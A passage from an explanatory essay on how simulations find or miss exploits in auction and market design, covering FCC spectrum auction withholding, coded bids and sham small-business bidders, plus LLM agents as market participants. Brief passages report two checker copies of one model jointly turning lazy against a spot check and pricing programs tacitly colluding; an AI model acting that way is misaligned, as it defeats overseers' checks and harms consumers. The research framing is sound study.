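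Ranking can also distort behaviour. An agent that gives up $1 million to cost each rival $3 million moves up the table, but a company that cared only about profit would not do it. Some exploits that appear in competitions may therefore be false alarms for a real market. Deep Maize's blocking was not a false alarm, since it was worth doing for profit alone. FreeAgent's version is harder to judge because Kiekintveld and colleagues did not analyse it in the same way. FreeAgent paid far more for most of its parts than any other finalist did, and they suggest that this was partly the cost of disrupting its rivals.

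Prizes also give entrants a reason to hide what they find. The teams that discovered first-day buying in 2003 kept quiet about it, and the Michigan team, which had spotted it in the rules, did not want to publicise it either. Deep Maize did not block anyone until the second round of semi-finals, and FreeAgent's blocking strategy appeared in the final round a year later. If the organisers had fixed the rules based on the 2003 preliminary rounds, they could have known about the rush to buy but not about the blocking. Practice rounds will tend to miss the strategies that entrants think are most valuable, unless the organisers also pay for reports of exploits before the main competition.

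## Spectrum auctions: exploits that lay outside the model

Each team in the supply-chain game controlled one agent, and the organisers decided how many agents played. In a real auction, by contrast, companies can buy other participants beforehand, set up new companies to bid alongside them, or signal to each other through their bids. Bidders in US spectrum auctions have had opportunities to do all three, even though economists had studied the auction rules closely.

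### How the incentive auction worked

In 2016 and 2017 the FCC, the US communications regulator, bought licences from television stations and sold the freed spectrum to wireless carriers. The carriers wanted one continuous block of frequencies, but stations were scattered across it, and if every station had to agree to leave, each could have held out for a huge price. Ausubel, Aperjis and Baranov (2017), in *Market Design and the FCC Incentive Auction*, credit the FCC's Evan Kwerel with the solution. A station that didn't want to sell could stay on the air but might have to move to a lower channel that another station had given up. So the FCC needed enough stations to sell, but no particular one, which meant stations had to compete.

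Offers to the stations started high and fell round by round. Each station's offer was a common base price multiplied by its "broadcast volume", which the FCC calculated as follows:

broadcast volume = 17.253 × √(population served × number of interference constraints)

The base price started at 900 and the largest volume was 1,000,000, so the highest opening offer was $900 million. In each round, a station could accept its reduced offer or leave the auction for good and stay on the air.

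Every station that left the auction took up room on the remaining channels, so before reducing a station's offer, the FCC ran a program to check that the station would still fit if it left too. The auction needed about 75,000 of these checks. The program had to respect more than a million restrictions because nearby stations can interfere with each other. Once a station no longer fitted, its offer stopped falling and the FCC provisionally bought its licence at that price.

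The carriers then bid for the spectrum that these purchases would free. If their bids didn't cover the cost, the FCC lowered its target for how much spectrum to clear and resumed both auctions. The process took four stages.

| Stage | Spectrum to clear | Stations demanded | Carriers offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | $86.4bn | $23.1bn |
| 2 | 114 MHz | $54.6bn | $21.5bn |
| 3 | 108 MHz | $40.3bn | $19.7bn |
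| 4 | 84 MHz | $10.1bn | $19.6bn |

In the end, 145 stations went off the air and 30 moved to less desirable channels in return for payment.

### Why the owner of one station should bid truthfully

Suppose a station is worth $5 million to its owner. If the owner leaves the auction while the offer is above $5 million, they give up a possible profit, and if they stay after it drops below $5 million, they risk selling at a loss. Staying longer can't raise their price, because the price depends on when other stations use up the remaining room. The owner's best strategy is therefore to stay until the offer falls to $5 million and then leave.

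Milgrom and Segal, who were on the team that advised the FCC on the design, prove this for a class of auctions in *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (2019). The owner only needs to know that its offer will never rise and that it can leave whenever the offer falls. It doesn't need to understand the price formula or trust the FCC to follow it.

Milgrom and Segal also prove that no group of bidders can depart from truthful bidding in a way that makes every member strictly better off. But they note that the owner of a station that will stay on the air anyway can raise another station's price by asking for more, at no cost. Separate owners have little reason to do this, but someone who owns both stations has a reason to. The proof that truthful bidding is best covers only bidders with a single item to sell.

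### Withholding one station to raise the price of another

*Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction* (Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. Three stations have the same broadcast volume, so the same price applies to each, starting at 900. Only one channel is left for them. Stations A and B, worth 100 and 300, belong to the same owner. Station C, worth 500, belongs to someone else.

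If everyone bids truthfully, C leaves when the price reaches 500 and takes the channel. A and B no longer fit, so the FCC buys both at 500. Their owner receives 1,000 for stations worth 400, a gain of 600.

Now suppose the owner keeps B out of the auction. B takes the channel at the start, and the FCC has to buy A and C at 900 each. The owner receives 900 for a station worth 100, a gain of 800, and still has B. The FCC clears the same number of stations as before, but pays 1,800 instead of 1,000. It also takes C off the air even though B is worth less.

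A test that measured regret separately for each station would find none, because B would lose a profit of 200 by staying out and A can't raise its own price. But the owner of both has a regret of 200, because A gains 400 when B stays out.

Withholding pays in this kind of example when the extra revenue on the station sold exceeds the profit given up on the other:

(900 − s) × volume of station sold > s × volume of station withheld − value of station withheld

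Here, s is the base price at which the rival would have dropped out of the auction. In the example, the left side is 400 and the right side is 200. The best station to withhold has a small broadcast volume and does well as a business, while the best one to sell has a large volume.

An owner can sometimes profit from the opposite trick of keeping a station in the auction after the offer for it has fallen below the station's value. If a rival leaves first, the owner may sell both of its stations when it would otherwise have sold neither.

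### Simulating owners instead of stations

Doraszelski and colleagues (*American Economic Review*, March 2025) estimated what withholding could cost nationally. They first worked out what each of 1,670 stations was worth to its owner. For most commercial stations, they estimated annual cash flow from advertising revenue and industry accounts, then multiplied it by a ratio based on past station sales. If the licence and broadcast tower alone were worth more, they used that value instead. Because these estimates were uncertain, they drew 100 sets of values and simulated the auction with each.

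In the baseline simulation, every station bid truthfully, as if it had its own owner. In the strategic version, anyone who owned several stations in the same local market could choose, for each station, whether to bid truthfully or withhold it. The researchers tried every combination of these choices to find all the equilibria. Pittsburgh alone had 42,987 combinations. For the 84 MHz target, the simulations took 23,710 processor-days.

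Allowing only two bids per station is less limiting than it might seem. The researchers prove that when an owner can profit by asking for more than a station is worth, withholding the station altogether is normally at least as profitable. The proof only covers an owner's best response, so intermediate bids could still produce other equilibria. The simulations also left out the strategy of staying in the auction too long.

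| | 126 MHz target | 84 MHz target |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted payout, truthful bidding | $15.8bn | $2.5bn |
| Predicted payout, strategic bidding | $22.5bn | $2.8bn |
| Increase from strategic bidding | 42.4% | 13.5% |
| Increase after the proposed rule change | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Payout in the real auction | $86.4bn (demanded) | $10.1bn (paid) |

The increases are averages over the equilibria in each market. At the higher target, the increase ranges from about 30% to 57%, depending on which equilibria the owners reach. The effect is smaller at 84 MHz because the FCC needs fewer than half as many stations. Cheap stations with similar values then set the price, so removing one changes it less.

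Only about 38 of the 344 stations that shared an owner with another station in the same market had to stay out of the auction to produce the higher payouts at 126 MHz, and about 26 at 84 MHz. Owners of single stations gained almost as much as owners who withheld stations. In one simulated equilibrium in Philadelphia, the private equity firm NRJ gave up a profit of $41 million on one station and gained $210 million on another.

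The proposed rule would require an owner that withholds a station to also withhold all its stations with larger broadcast volumes. An owner could no longer hold back a minor station to raise the price of a major one. The rule removes 89% of the increase at the higher target and 71% at the lower one. The researchers recalculated the equilibria under the new rule but kept ownership fixed, so their result doesn't show whether investors would have bought different stations to get around it. They also acknowledge that the rule might not survive a legal challenge.

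### Known in theory, measured too late

The first public version of the study appeared in April 2016, after bidding had begun on 29 March. The FCC had announced the auction's format in June 2014, which left almost two years in which such a simulation could have influenced the rules.

The designers knew about the incentive to withhold. Economists had described its mirror image, in which buyers hold back demand to keep prices low, as early as 1979. Milgrom and Segal acknowledge the problem but say it became more important after the design was largely complete, when investors bought several stations in the same markets. Those purchases explain only part of the problem, because most of the concentration had existed for years. Doraszelski and colleagues count 1,368 stations whose owners had more than one, and private equity firms held just 48 of them. But the firms chose their stations well, and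 owned 13 of the 20 that most often had to stay out of the auction for payouts to rise at the lower target.

### What the private equity firms did

Three firms, LocusPoint, NRJ and OTA, bought those 48 stations between 2011 and 2015 for about $380 million. Many of them were failing or in financial distress, but they tended to reach large populations and interfere with many neighbours, so the FCC made high offers for them. The firms sold 19 stations in the auction and another 26 soon afterwards, and each firm lost money overall on the later sales.

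OTA had paid $79 million for 23 stations. It sold ten to the FCC for $441 million and later sold others for $38 million. These figures match the 509% return reported for one firm in *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction*, the researchers' summary of their study for Microeconomic Insights. The researchers believe such a profit would have been impossible without highly strategic bidding. Ausubel and colleagues, who helped design and run the auction, also think OTA may have withheld stations, for instance in Pittsburgh, where it owned eleven and sold five.

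The unsold stations are weaker evidence of strategic bidding than they seem, because speculators who bid truthfully would also have been left with some when the FCC bought far fewer than it had first planned. In the simulations at 84 MHz, the three firms sell an average of 18.6 stations with truthful bidding and 18.5 with strategic bidding, so the 19 actual sales fit either explanation. The profits don't settle the question either, because the $441 million that OTA actually received is far above what the simulations predict with either truthful bidding ($51 million) or strategic bidding ($60 million).

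In data that the FCC released later, about 64% of independently owned stations took part in the auction, compared with 53% of stations whose owners had several. The gap is another hint of withholding, but some large chains had said publicly that they had little interest in selling.

### Why the simulation predicted too little

The simulated payouts were about a quarter of the real ones at both targets. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the gap to two assumptions.

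First, they assumed that nearly all eligible stations would take part, but only 898 of the 1,670 did. With the actual participants, the predicted payout at 84 MHz rises from $2.8 billion to $4.8 billion, mainly because fewer stations compete to sell.

Second, owners in the simulation could withhold a station only to help their other stations in the same local market. But two thirds of the owners in Philadelphia also held stations in the surrounding region. Letting all of them coordinate across markets would have raised the number of combinations there from 729 to 8.8 trillion, so the researchers could test only one case. When NRJ also controlled a station near Harrisburg that could interfere with 161 others, payouts in Philadelphia rose further.

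Even with the actual participants, more than half of the $10.1 billion remains unexplained. The value estimates are also rough. The model's estimate for KCBS, a Los Angeles station, was $3.3 billion, but the station stayed in the auction until its offer fell to $205 million.

The researchers argue that they have probably underestimated the effect of withholding. That is plausible in dollars, but the percentage increase at 84 MHz falls from 13.5% to 9.8% when they use the actual participants. Some owners may have withheld stations by never entering them, and this calculation includes those absences in its baseline. The simulation is therefore good evidence that the rules rewarded withholding and that a particular change would have reduced the reward, but it can't establish how much of the $10.1 billion was due to withholding.

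### The case that the auction succeeded

Ausubel and colleagues point out that the carriers paid about twice what the stations received, so the spectrum almost certainly went to a more valuable use. They doubt this would have happened without such an auction. They are insiders with an interest in saying so, but Doraszelski and colleagues agree that the auction was a success overall. It left more than $7 billion for the US Treasury.

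Milgrom and Segal defend designing the rules around owners of single stations. They say the main challenge was to attract hundreds of small broadcasters, few of which would hire expensive advisers. A rule that made the best strategy obvious gave these broadcasters a reason to take part. The simulations partly support this, since low participation raised the predicted payout at 84 MHz much more than withholding did.

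Withholding also seems to have had little effect on which stations sold. At the lower target, about 96% of the stations that sell with truthful bidding also sell with strategic bidding, but at higher prices. Withholding therefore barely interfered with moving spectrum to better uses, but it was an exploit at taxpayers' expense if the auction was also meant to do this cheaply.

The estimated effect of withholding is too small to have made the early stages fail, which would have been more serious because those failures left less spectrum for mobile phones. If withholding had raised the stations' first-stage demands by 42.4%, they would have demanded about $61 billion without it instead of $86.4 billion, and the carriers were offering $23.1 billion. To make the third stage fail, withholding would have had to more than double the stations' demands.

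### Messages in the last three digits

In the incentive auction, stations saw little beyond their own offers, and the FCC prohibited communication between them. Bidders in the FCC's earlier auctions had known far more about each other. From August 1996 to January 1997, the FCC simultaneously auctioned 1,479 mobile-phone licences in 493 local markets. Bidders could offer any whole-dollar amount above a minimum, and after each round the FCC published every bid with the bidder's name.

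*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some bidders apparently used the last digits of their bids to divide up the licences. Two companies, USWest and McLeod, kept outbidding each other for a licence in Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378. USWest then bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the highest bid, $287,000, for 35 rounds. The last three digits matched Rochester's market number, so McLeod could see why USWest was bidding against it in Waterloo. McLeod had to bid $345,000 to get Waterloo back, and it then made another bid for Rochester. USWest responded by bidding $62,378 in Marshalltown, Iowa, another market where McLeod was ahead. McLeod stopped bidding for Rochester, and USWest won it.

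The digits added almost nothing to bids of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, so a model of the auction would naturally treat $313,378 and $313,000 as practically the same bid.

Cramton and Schwartz searched all 23,157 bids and found 37 bouts of retaliation, most by six of the 153 bidders. Those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. In the two blocks of licences open to companies of any size, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. But prices were not noticeably lower in the markets where a bidder successfully used these signals. Cramton and Schwartz suggest that bidders fought hardest over the most contested licences, and that the threat of retaliation may have kept prices down elsewhere. They stress that the evidence is circumstantial and make no claim about what any bidder intended.

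The FCC later made bidders choose from a short menu of fixed increments, which makes it much harder to hide a message in the digits. This change probably did more to stop the coded messages than the retaliation. Bidders had put market numbers in their bids in 23 of the 37 bouts and succeeded in 12 of those. In the other 14 they retaliated without any code and succeeded in seven, almost the same rate. A rival that is suddenly outbid in a market where the attacker had shown no interest can often work out why.

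### One company, three bidders

In the AWS-3 auction of 2014 and 2015, the FCC offered a 25% discount to "very small businesses", those with average annual revenues of no more than $15 million. Two new companies with almost no revenue, Northstar and SNR, placed winning bids of $13.3 billion and claimed discounts worth about $3.3 billion. The satellite-television company DISH, whose annual revenues exceeded $13 billion, owned 85% of each and financed about 98% of their winning bids.

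Millett (2022) describes the arrangement in an opinion for a federal appeals court, *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission*. DISH managed both companies' businesses and could veto their important decisions. It also coordinated its bidding with theirs, and the two companies did not compete with each other. Each company had one 30-day window to sell itself to DISH at a guaranteed profit. If it let the window pass, it would have to repay billions of dollars of debt within two years, with far too little revenue to do so.

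The FCC anticipated sham small businesses, and its rules counted the revenues of anyone who controlled a bidder, formally or in practice. But a bidder only had to certify before the auction that it qualified, and the FCC judged control afterward, case by case. FCC staff had previously granted discounts to some companies that large investors supervised extensively, so it was unclear what counted as control.

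In August 2015 the FCC ruled that DISH controlled both companies and refused them the discounts. The companies paid full price for some licences and defaulted on the other 197, according to Wireless Estimator's *D.C. Circuit will not reverse FCC’s ruling that Dish controlled AWS-3 spectrum*. For the defaulted licences, they owed any shortfall when the FCC resold them, plus a 15% penalty.

In 2017 the appeals court upheld the FCC's finding that DISH controlled the companies, but said the FCC should have given them a chance to change their agreements with DISH. The companies changed the agreements, but in 2020 the FCC decided that DISH was still in control. The court upheld that decision in June 2022. By then the companies had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in interim penalties, and the final amount was still undecided. Northstar took the case to the Supreme Court, where the U.S. Department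 of Justice defended the FCC and put Northstar's share of the discount at nearly $2 billion.

The discount claim therefore failed, but only because the FCC investigated the bidders' contracts. Their bids alone would not have revealed who qualified for the discount. The bidding was already over by then, so refusing the discounts could not restore the competition the auction would have had if DISH, Northstar and SNR had bid against each other.

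### Who counts as one player

A search for new strategies doesn't change the simulator's list of players or what they can see and do. All three exploits depended on those inputs. Withholding is profitable when one owner controls two stations that the model treats as separate players. DISH did the reverse by entering the auction as several bidders, which the discount rules assumed were independent. The coded bids let bidders communicate through a channel that a model of prices would leave out.

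Withholding would have been the easiest of the three to find by simulation. Doraszelski and colleagues only had to model an owner of several stations that could keep some of them out of the auction. A simulation could find the DISH arrangement only if it included the stage before the auction, when a company decides how many bidders to create, and the FCC's review afterwards.

Coded bids would be harder to find, even if simulated bidders could see every digit, because a threat gains a bidder nothing if its rivals have not learned to respond to it. A search that adds one best response at a time could miss such a threat for the same reason it missed the two checkers who both mark the longest answers "faulty".

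The first mistake can also occur when testing the checker scheme. With the spot check in place, an honest checker doesn't gain by turning lazy if the other stays honest. But if both checkers are copies of one model, and training rewards that model for their combined payoff, they gain by turning lazy together. A test that treated them as two separate players would wrongly find that honesty is stable.

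## Spectrum auctions: how assumptions about bidders change the answer

Even when a simulation includes the right players, it needs assumptions about how much each bidder values the licences and how cleverly it bids. Changing either assumption can reverse the conclusion about an auction rule. Neil Newman and Kevin Leyton-Brown, computer scientists at the University of British Columbia, encountered both problems in two studies with different co-authors.

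### Running two designs on the same bidders

The first study, *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* by Newman, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, reran the FCC's purchase of television licences under alternative rules. The researchers drew a random value for every station, ran the auction under the FCC's rules, then changed one rule and ran it again with the same values. They normally compared the two auctions for 50 sets of values. Station values vary so much between draws that chance could easily hide a rule's effect, and using the same values in both auctions removes most of this random variation.

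The simulations covered 1,813 stations across the mainland US. Most of the simulations had a single stage with a target of 84 MHz. The researchers judged each design by how much the FCC paid and by the total value of the stations it took off the air.

Every simulated station acted for itself and bid straightforwardly, meaning that in each round it chose the most profitable option at current prices without considering later rounds. This is the best strategy for an owner who has one station and can only sell it or stay on the air.

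The researchers used two models of what stations are worth. The first came from Doraszelski and colleagues' study of withholding. Newman and colleagues built the second from bids that the FCC released two years after the auction. For example, a station that accepted $50 million and then refused $45 million is presumably worth an amount in between. They used such limits to estimate how much the value per viewer varies, then set each station's value by multiplying a random draw from that range by the population the station reaches.

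Most eligible stations broadcast in the UHF band, which the FCC wanted to clear. The two models predict very different turnouts among these 1,407 UHF stations. Under the first model, 1,196 of them took part in all 10,000 draws. Under the second, about 60% took part on average, close to the real figure of 64%.

The second model fits better partly because the researchers fitted it to that auction. It also assumes that owners bid what their stations are worth to them, so if an owner kept one station out to raise the price of another, the model treats the missing station as worth more than its opening offer.

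### What held under both models

The FCC also included the VHF band, whose channels are less desirable. A UHF station could accept a smaller payment to move there, and the FCC could pay a VHF station to go off the air and make room. These options made the auction far more complicated, and truthful bidding was no longer provably the best strategy.

Including the VHF band seems to have been worth the added complexity. In the simulations, the FCC would have paid 23% more without it under the first value model and 32% more under the second. The stations taken off the air would have been worth 5% and 12% more, respectively. When Newman and colleagues varied how much UHF stations valued a VHF channel, the estimated saving stayed between 14% and 26%.

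This agreement makes the result more credible with respect to station values, but both models used the same bidding rule. In the real auction, only 13% of bids to move to the upper VHF channels and 52% of bids to move to the lower ones succeeded. A clever station might therefore have bid for a VHF channel before that was its most profitable option. The researchers did not know of a more realistic rule they could apply to every bidder.

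Two other findings kept the same direction but varied in size. One was that replacing the FCC's custom program for checking whether stations fit with the best off-the-shelf alternative raised average costs by 22% to 45%. Newman and Leyton-Brown had helped write the custom program, but it did better in every simulation, so their interest in the result hardly matters.

Under the first model, working down to 84 MHz through four stages, as the FCC did, cost 50% more than starting at 84 MHz, and under the second it cost 19% more. The researchers propose selling to the carriers first at each target, then stopping the purchase of stations as soon as it costs more than the carriers will pay. In the real auction, the stations' price passed $50 billion in the first round, but the FCC spent a month finishing that stage of the purchase, and the carriers later offered $23 billion.

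### Lower offers for stations with fewer viewers

The FCC's formula gave lower opening offers to stations that reached fewer people, on the assumption that those stations would probably sell for less. Their owners formed a coalition to fight the formula. Newman and colleagues compared population-based opening offers with equal offers for all stations, and the result depended on how they modeled the stations' value to their owners.

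| | First value model | Second value model |
|---|---|---|
| VHF band included | Equal offers cost 39% more | Population-based offers cost 5% more |
| UHF band only | Equal offers cost 5% more | Population-based offers cost 2% more |

The FCC's formula combined population with interference. Under the first model, removing population raised costs by 24% when the VHF band was included but cut them by 7% when it was not. Under the second model, every alternative the researchers tried was cheaper on average than the FCC's formula. Including population therefore clearly lowered costs in only one of the four cases.

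One possible reason is that population predicts a station's value poorly in the second model. *Incentive Auction Design Alternatives* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and colleagues, 2022), a preprint of the study, reports fitted values per viewer ranging from about 33 cents to about $6,000. With a range that wide, many small stations would refuse a low offer.

A designer working before the auction could not have built the second model, because the bids did not exist yet. Simulations with the first model would have strongly supported population-based offers, and the designer could not have seen from the results that this conclusion depended on the choice of model.

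### Simulations that came before the auction

According to Newman and colleagues, the FCC used simulations to check the robustness of many parts of the auction design but published few of the results. In 2014 Kearns and Dworkin simulated which sets of stations could fit into fewer channels, in some runs tossing a coin to decide whether each station took part. In 2015 Peter Cramton and three co-authors used simulations to lobby for changes to the price formula and for the removal of a rule called dynamic reserve pricing, which the FCC eventually dropped. The value model used by Cramton's group was not public, so outsiders could not check how much the results depended on it.

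Newman and colleagues' study came too late to influence the auction. They had suggested one improvement before the auction, a better order for checking whether stations fit, and the design team liked it. But the FCC had already published its rules and could no longer change them. The later simulations suggest that the new order would have made little difference, changing average costs by only about 1%.

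### Two ways to drop a licence

In the second study, d'Eon and colleagues tested the other assumption, how cleverly bidders bid. They examined clock auctions, which the US and Canada use to sell spectrum. In each round, bidders state how many licences of each kind they want at current prices, and the price rises for any kind where demand exceeds supply. A bidder's total request, measured in points proportional to bandwidth, can never grow. The auctioneer also refuses any request to drop licences if granting it would push demand for that kind below supply.

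In the main experiment, two bidders compete for one full licence and four partial licences, each with 60% of the full licence's bandwidth. Both bidders have been asking for three partial licences. After two rounds, the price of a partial licence has risen from $7 million to $7.72 million, or $12.87 million for the same bandwidth as a full licence. The full licence costs only $12 million, so each bidder may want to drop two partial licences and take the full one.

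If both try this at once, they ask to drop four partial licences. The auctioneer can accept only two of those drops, because the bidders want six and there are four for sale. It could choose them in either of two ways:

- **Drop by bidder.** The auctioneer picks a bidder at random and processes its whole request first. That bidder switches to the full licence, and the other keeps its three partial licences. Canada used this rule in its 3500 MHz auction.
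- **Drop by licence.** The auctioneer splits the requests into four single drops and processes them in random order. Two times in three, each bidder drops one licence. Neither has then freed enough points to take the full licence, so it goes unsold and each bidder ends up with two partial ones.

That last outcome is bad for both bidders. Two partial licences are 35% of the bandwidth on sale, compared with 53% for three and 47% for a successful switch. The simulated bidders need between 35% and 50% of the bandwidth to get half of their maximum value, and their value changes fastest around that point.

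### Learning bidders avoid the lottery

d'Eon and colleagues let bidders learn by playing the auction repeatedly. Each bidder had between one and seven equally likely sets of values and did not know which set its rival had drawn. The researchers created 25 such games and ran each under both rules with two learning algorithms, ten times per algorithm, for a total of 1,000 runs.

The first algorithm, Monte Carlo counterfactual regret minimisation (MCCFR), keeps a separate record for every situation a bidder can face and favours the actions that would have earned more in the past. The second, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a neural network. NashConv is the total that bidders could gain if each changed only its own strategy while the others kept theirs. The researchers discarded 24 runs with a NashConv above 0.1. Of the 976 they kept, 904 had a NashConv of exactly zero.

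When the auctioneer dropped by bidder, both bidders sometimes tried to switch at once. At worst they kept what they had, and the lottery ended the auction immediately. When the auctioneer dropped by licence, no equilibrium included a lottery. Bidders avoided switching at the same time, and in many games they bid for longer and pushed prices up. With three or more sets of values per bidder, dropping by licence could therefore produce longer auctions and more revenue.

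Straightforward bidders don't foresee the lottery, so they behave the same way under both rules and the auctions last equally long. But dropping by licence often leaves a licence unsold and brings in less money. A designer who simulated only these bidders would choose the wrong rule for raising revenue. Real bidders would also have a reason to bid differently, since the NashConv of straightforward bidding ranged from 0.18 to 3.10 in the games with seven sets of values.

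### A third bidder

The researchers then tried larger games, with three bidders and a fifth partial licence. The revenue ranking reversed again.

| Simulated bidders | Longer auctions | More revenue | Higher total value to winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, learning | By licence | By licence | By bidder |
| Two, straightforward | Same length | By bidder | By bidder |
| Three, learning | By bidder | By bidder | By bidder |

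d'Eon and colleagues suggest that dropping by bidder lets all three safely try to switch, which leaves room for more competition in the next round. But they had also raised the price steps from 5% to 20% to keep the games small enough to solve, and changed the bidders' values. The experiment can't separate these changes from the effect of the third bidder.

The results are also less secure. PPO mostly failed, with a NashConv above 3 in almost all of the 37 runs that the researchers could check and above 10 in most of them. With an hour of computing per run, they could check only 46 of MCCFR's 100 runs. MCCFR did well in those, with a NashConv of zero in 36 and never more than 0.03, but the reported outcomes include all 100.

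The last column of the table is the most useful for a designer. Dropping by bidder tended to give licences to bidders who valued them more, whichever bidders the researchers simulated. A regulator that cared mainly about this would have had a fairly stable answer, but the answer for revenue changed with the simulated bidders.

### Which equilibria to take seriously

d'Eon and colleagues draw practical lessons from these experiments, and the first is to give bidders private information. When each bidder knew the other's values, the two rules produced the same revenue in most games, because bidders could coordinate well enough to avoid a lottery under either rule. A simulation with full information would have hidden the difference between the rules altogether.

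Bidders that learn together can also settle into equilibria that depend on perfect coordination. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, programs trained together can score almost perfectly with each other but score zero with partners from another training run. To discourage such fragile equilibria, the researchers made opponents "tremble" in training by bidding at random 1% of the time. Trembling did not affect how close MCCFR came to equilibrium by the end of training. The researchers kept it because they expected it to make the equilibria less fragile, though they did not measure this.

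A third problem is that bidders can be indifferent between strategies. A bidder that is certain to lose earns nothing whether it drops out at once or drives up its rival's price. The researchers therefore added a small penalty for less profitable bids during training, which nudged indifferent bidders towards straightforward bidding. MCCFR then reached exact equilibria more often.

These modelling choices make sense for predicting ordinary behaviour, but they could hide exploits. A designer would want to know if bidders can drive up a rival's price at no cost to themselves. d'Eon and colleagues say that close coordination would probably require illegal collusion, yet some bidders in the FCC's 1996 auction apparently coordinated through the last digits of their bids. Learning programs may not need even such signals. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2020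 experiment in which independent pricing programs learned, without explicit communication, to keep prices high and punish any program that undercut them. A team looking for exploits should probably run the search both with and without these modelling choices.

Modelling shortcuts can also produce false alarms. When the researchers capped the number of rounds and gave every bidder a loss if the auction reached the cap, weak bidders learned to threaten to keep bidding until then, and stronger bidders gave up a licence to avoid the loss. The threat worked only because of the artificial cap, so the researchers advise against having one.

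Even after such precautions, many games have several equilibria. d'Eon and colleagues recommend repeating the learning with different random seeds and reporting the full range of outcomes. They advise against treating the most common equilibrium as the most likely, because how often an equilibrium appears depends partly on the learning algorithm. If they had looked at only one equilibrium per game, they would have drawn very different conclusions about the two rules.

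### Paying bidders to keep bidding

*Reimbursement as a Revenue Instrument in Costly Clock Auctions* (Nelson, Stanick and colleagues, 2026) built on this work by studying auctions in which staying in for another round costs money, for instance because each bid requires a blockchain transaction. The seller can promise in advance to refund some of these costs and has to decide which rounds to refund.

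The researchers prove that, with two bidders and small costs, refunding only the last decision earns the seller more than any other schedule they compare. In their numerical example, it earns 8% more than the cheapest schedule that keeps bidders in as long as they would stay if bidding were free. Some auctions end earlier and sale receipts fall by 18%, but the seller saves more on refunds than it loses in receipts. A designer who assumed that bidders' behaviour had to stay the same would have missed the better schedule.

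Learning bidders reproduced this ranking in every two-bidder test. Across auctions with two to four bidders, 141 of the 150 combinations of learned strategies gave bidders chances of staying in that were within five percentage points of those predicted.

When the researchers compared 625 schedules for a four-bidder auction, a different one was best. It refunded half the cost in the second round and a quarter in the third, and earned about 4% more than refunding only the last decision. As in the study of dropped licences, this auction differed in other ways too, with higher costs and larger price steps.

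### Auctions too large for learning bidders

The largest games that d'Eon and colleagues tried had six licences. Canada's 2023 auction of 3800 MHz spectrum sold 4,099 to 20 bidders. In *Beyond Revenue and Welfare*, Jalili Shani, Joseph and colleagues (2025) say that learning methods still can't handle realistic spectrum auctions, so they simulated the Canadian auction with straightforward bidders.

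They worked out what the licences must have been worth to each company for its actual bids to make sense, then reran the auction with those values. Four of the five largest bidders they examined won exactly what they had actually won, and the fifth came close. Revenue was 6% below the real figure. For the 2021 auction of 3500 MHz spectrum, the same method gave revenue about 10% too low.

This is weaker support for straightforward bidding than it looks. The researchers fitted the values to the same auction they then simulated, and they acknowledge that this comes close to overfitting. Before fitting, they also removed cases in which a company dropped a licence and later asked for it again, which typically indicates strategic bidding. The real auction lasted 64 rounds by their count and included abrupt changes in demand, while the simulated one ended smoothly after 52.

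They then used the model to test a new rule, under which companies pay less for a licence if they promise to build their networks faster. The model predicted that fast coverage would reach another 3.3 million Canadians. That may be right if companies bid straightforwardly, but these simulated bidders could not look for ways to exploit the discounts. We can't tell from the model's fit to past auctions whether real companies would exploit the discounts, because the old rules offered none.

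An easier compromise is to model one bidder as strategic and the rest as straightforward. *Dynamics of multidimensional Simple Clock Auctions* (Zeroual, Akian and colleagues, 2025) analyses a bidder with complete information about its rivals. If the rivals treat licences as substitutes, the bidder's best strategy is to choose one set of licences and bid on it throughout. The paper illustrates this with a simplified version of Australia's 2017 spectrum auction. This kind of analysis can show what one company could gain when the others bid straightforwardly, but not what happens when several companies bid strategically.

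*Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Paul Tosta, Arnold and Brero, 2026) trains an auctioneer program to find prices at which supply meets demand in as few rounds as possible, while the simulated bidders follow a fixed, straightforward rule. In the simplest example, one item is for sale and the two bidders value it at 2 and 1, 4 and 3, or 6 and 5. The program first asks for about 3.5. If both accept, it raises the price to about 5.9, and if both refuse, it lowers the price to about 1.5. Two colluding bidders with values of 6 and 5 could therefore refuse the first price to bring the next one down to about 1.5. The training could not have revealed this, because its bidders never refused a price below their value.

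## Language-model agents as simulated participants

The simulated bidders in the spectrum studies either followed a fixed rule or learned to bid by playing the same auction many times. A language model can join a simulated market after reading a page of instructions, without training for that particular game. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that the same model can work in many different environments. In the studies below, the model chooses every move itself instead of writing a program that plays for it.

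### How the simulations work

Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online marketplace in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, with GPT-4o playing all ten sellers and ten buyers. Each seller's prompt gives its role, the rules, the actions it can take, and its goal, which is to maximise total profit over ten rounds. At the start of each round, the simulator reports the seller's rating, budget and past results. The seller writes out its reasoning and then picks an action in a fixed format. Buyers choose products, find out what they have bought, and rate the sellers. The simulator logs all of this, including the reasoning. The researchers ran each version of the market five times.

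A language model retains nothing between calls, so the simulator has to supply its memory. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024; updated August 2026), each agent sets prices for one firm. It sees the last 100 periods of prices and its own sales, along with notes it wrote to itself in the previous period. In a simpler test with no competitor, GPT-4 settled on the most profitable price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the researchers erased them. A designer who gives agents too little memory could easily mistake their failure to find an exploit for evidence that the scheme is safe.

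Language-model agents can do things that nobody listed as strategies, such as the impersonation by Zhang and Yang's attacker. They can also have weaknesses that coded agents lack. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft simulator (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), AI assistants shop for customers, for example by looking for a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking, while other agents represent businesses. Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A business could therefore do well by quickly making a mediocre offer. Coded shoppers that compared every offer would not have revealed this weakness, because it lies in the shoppers, not in the rules of the market.

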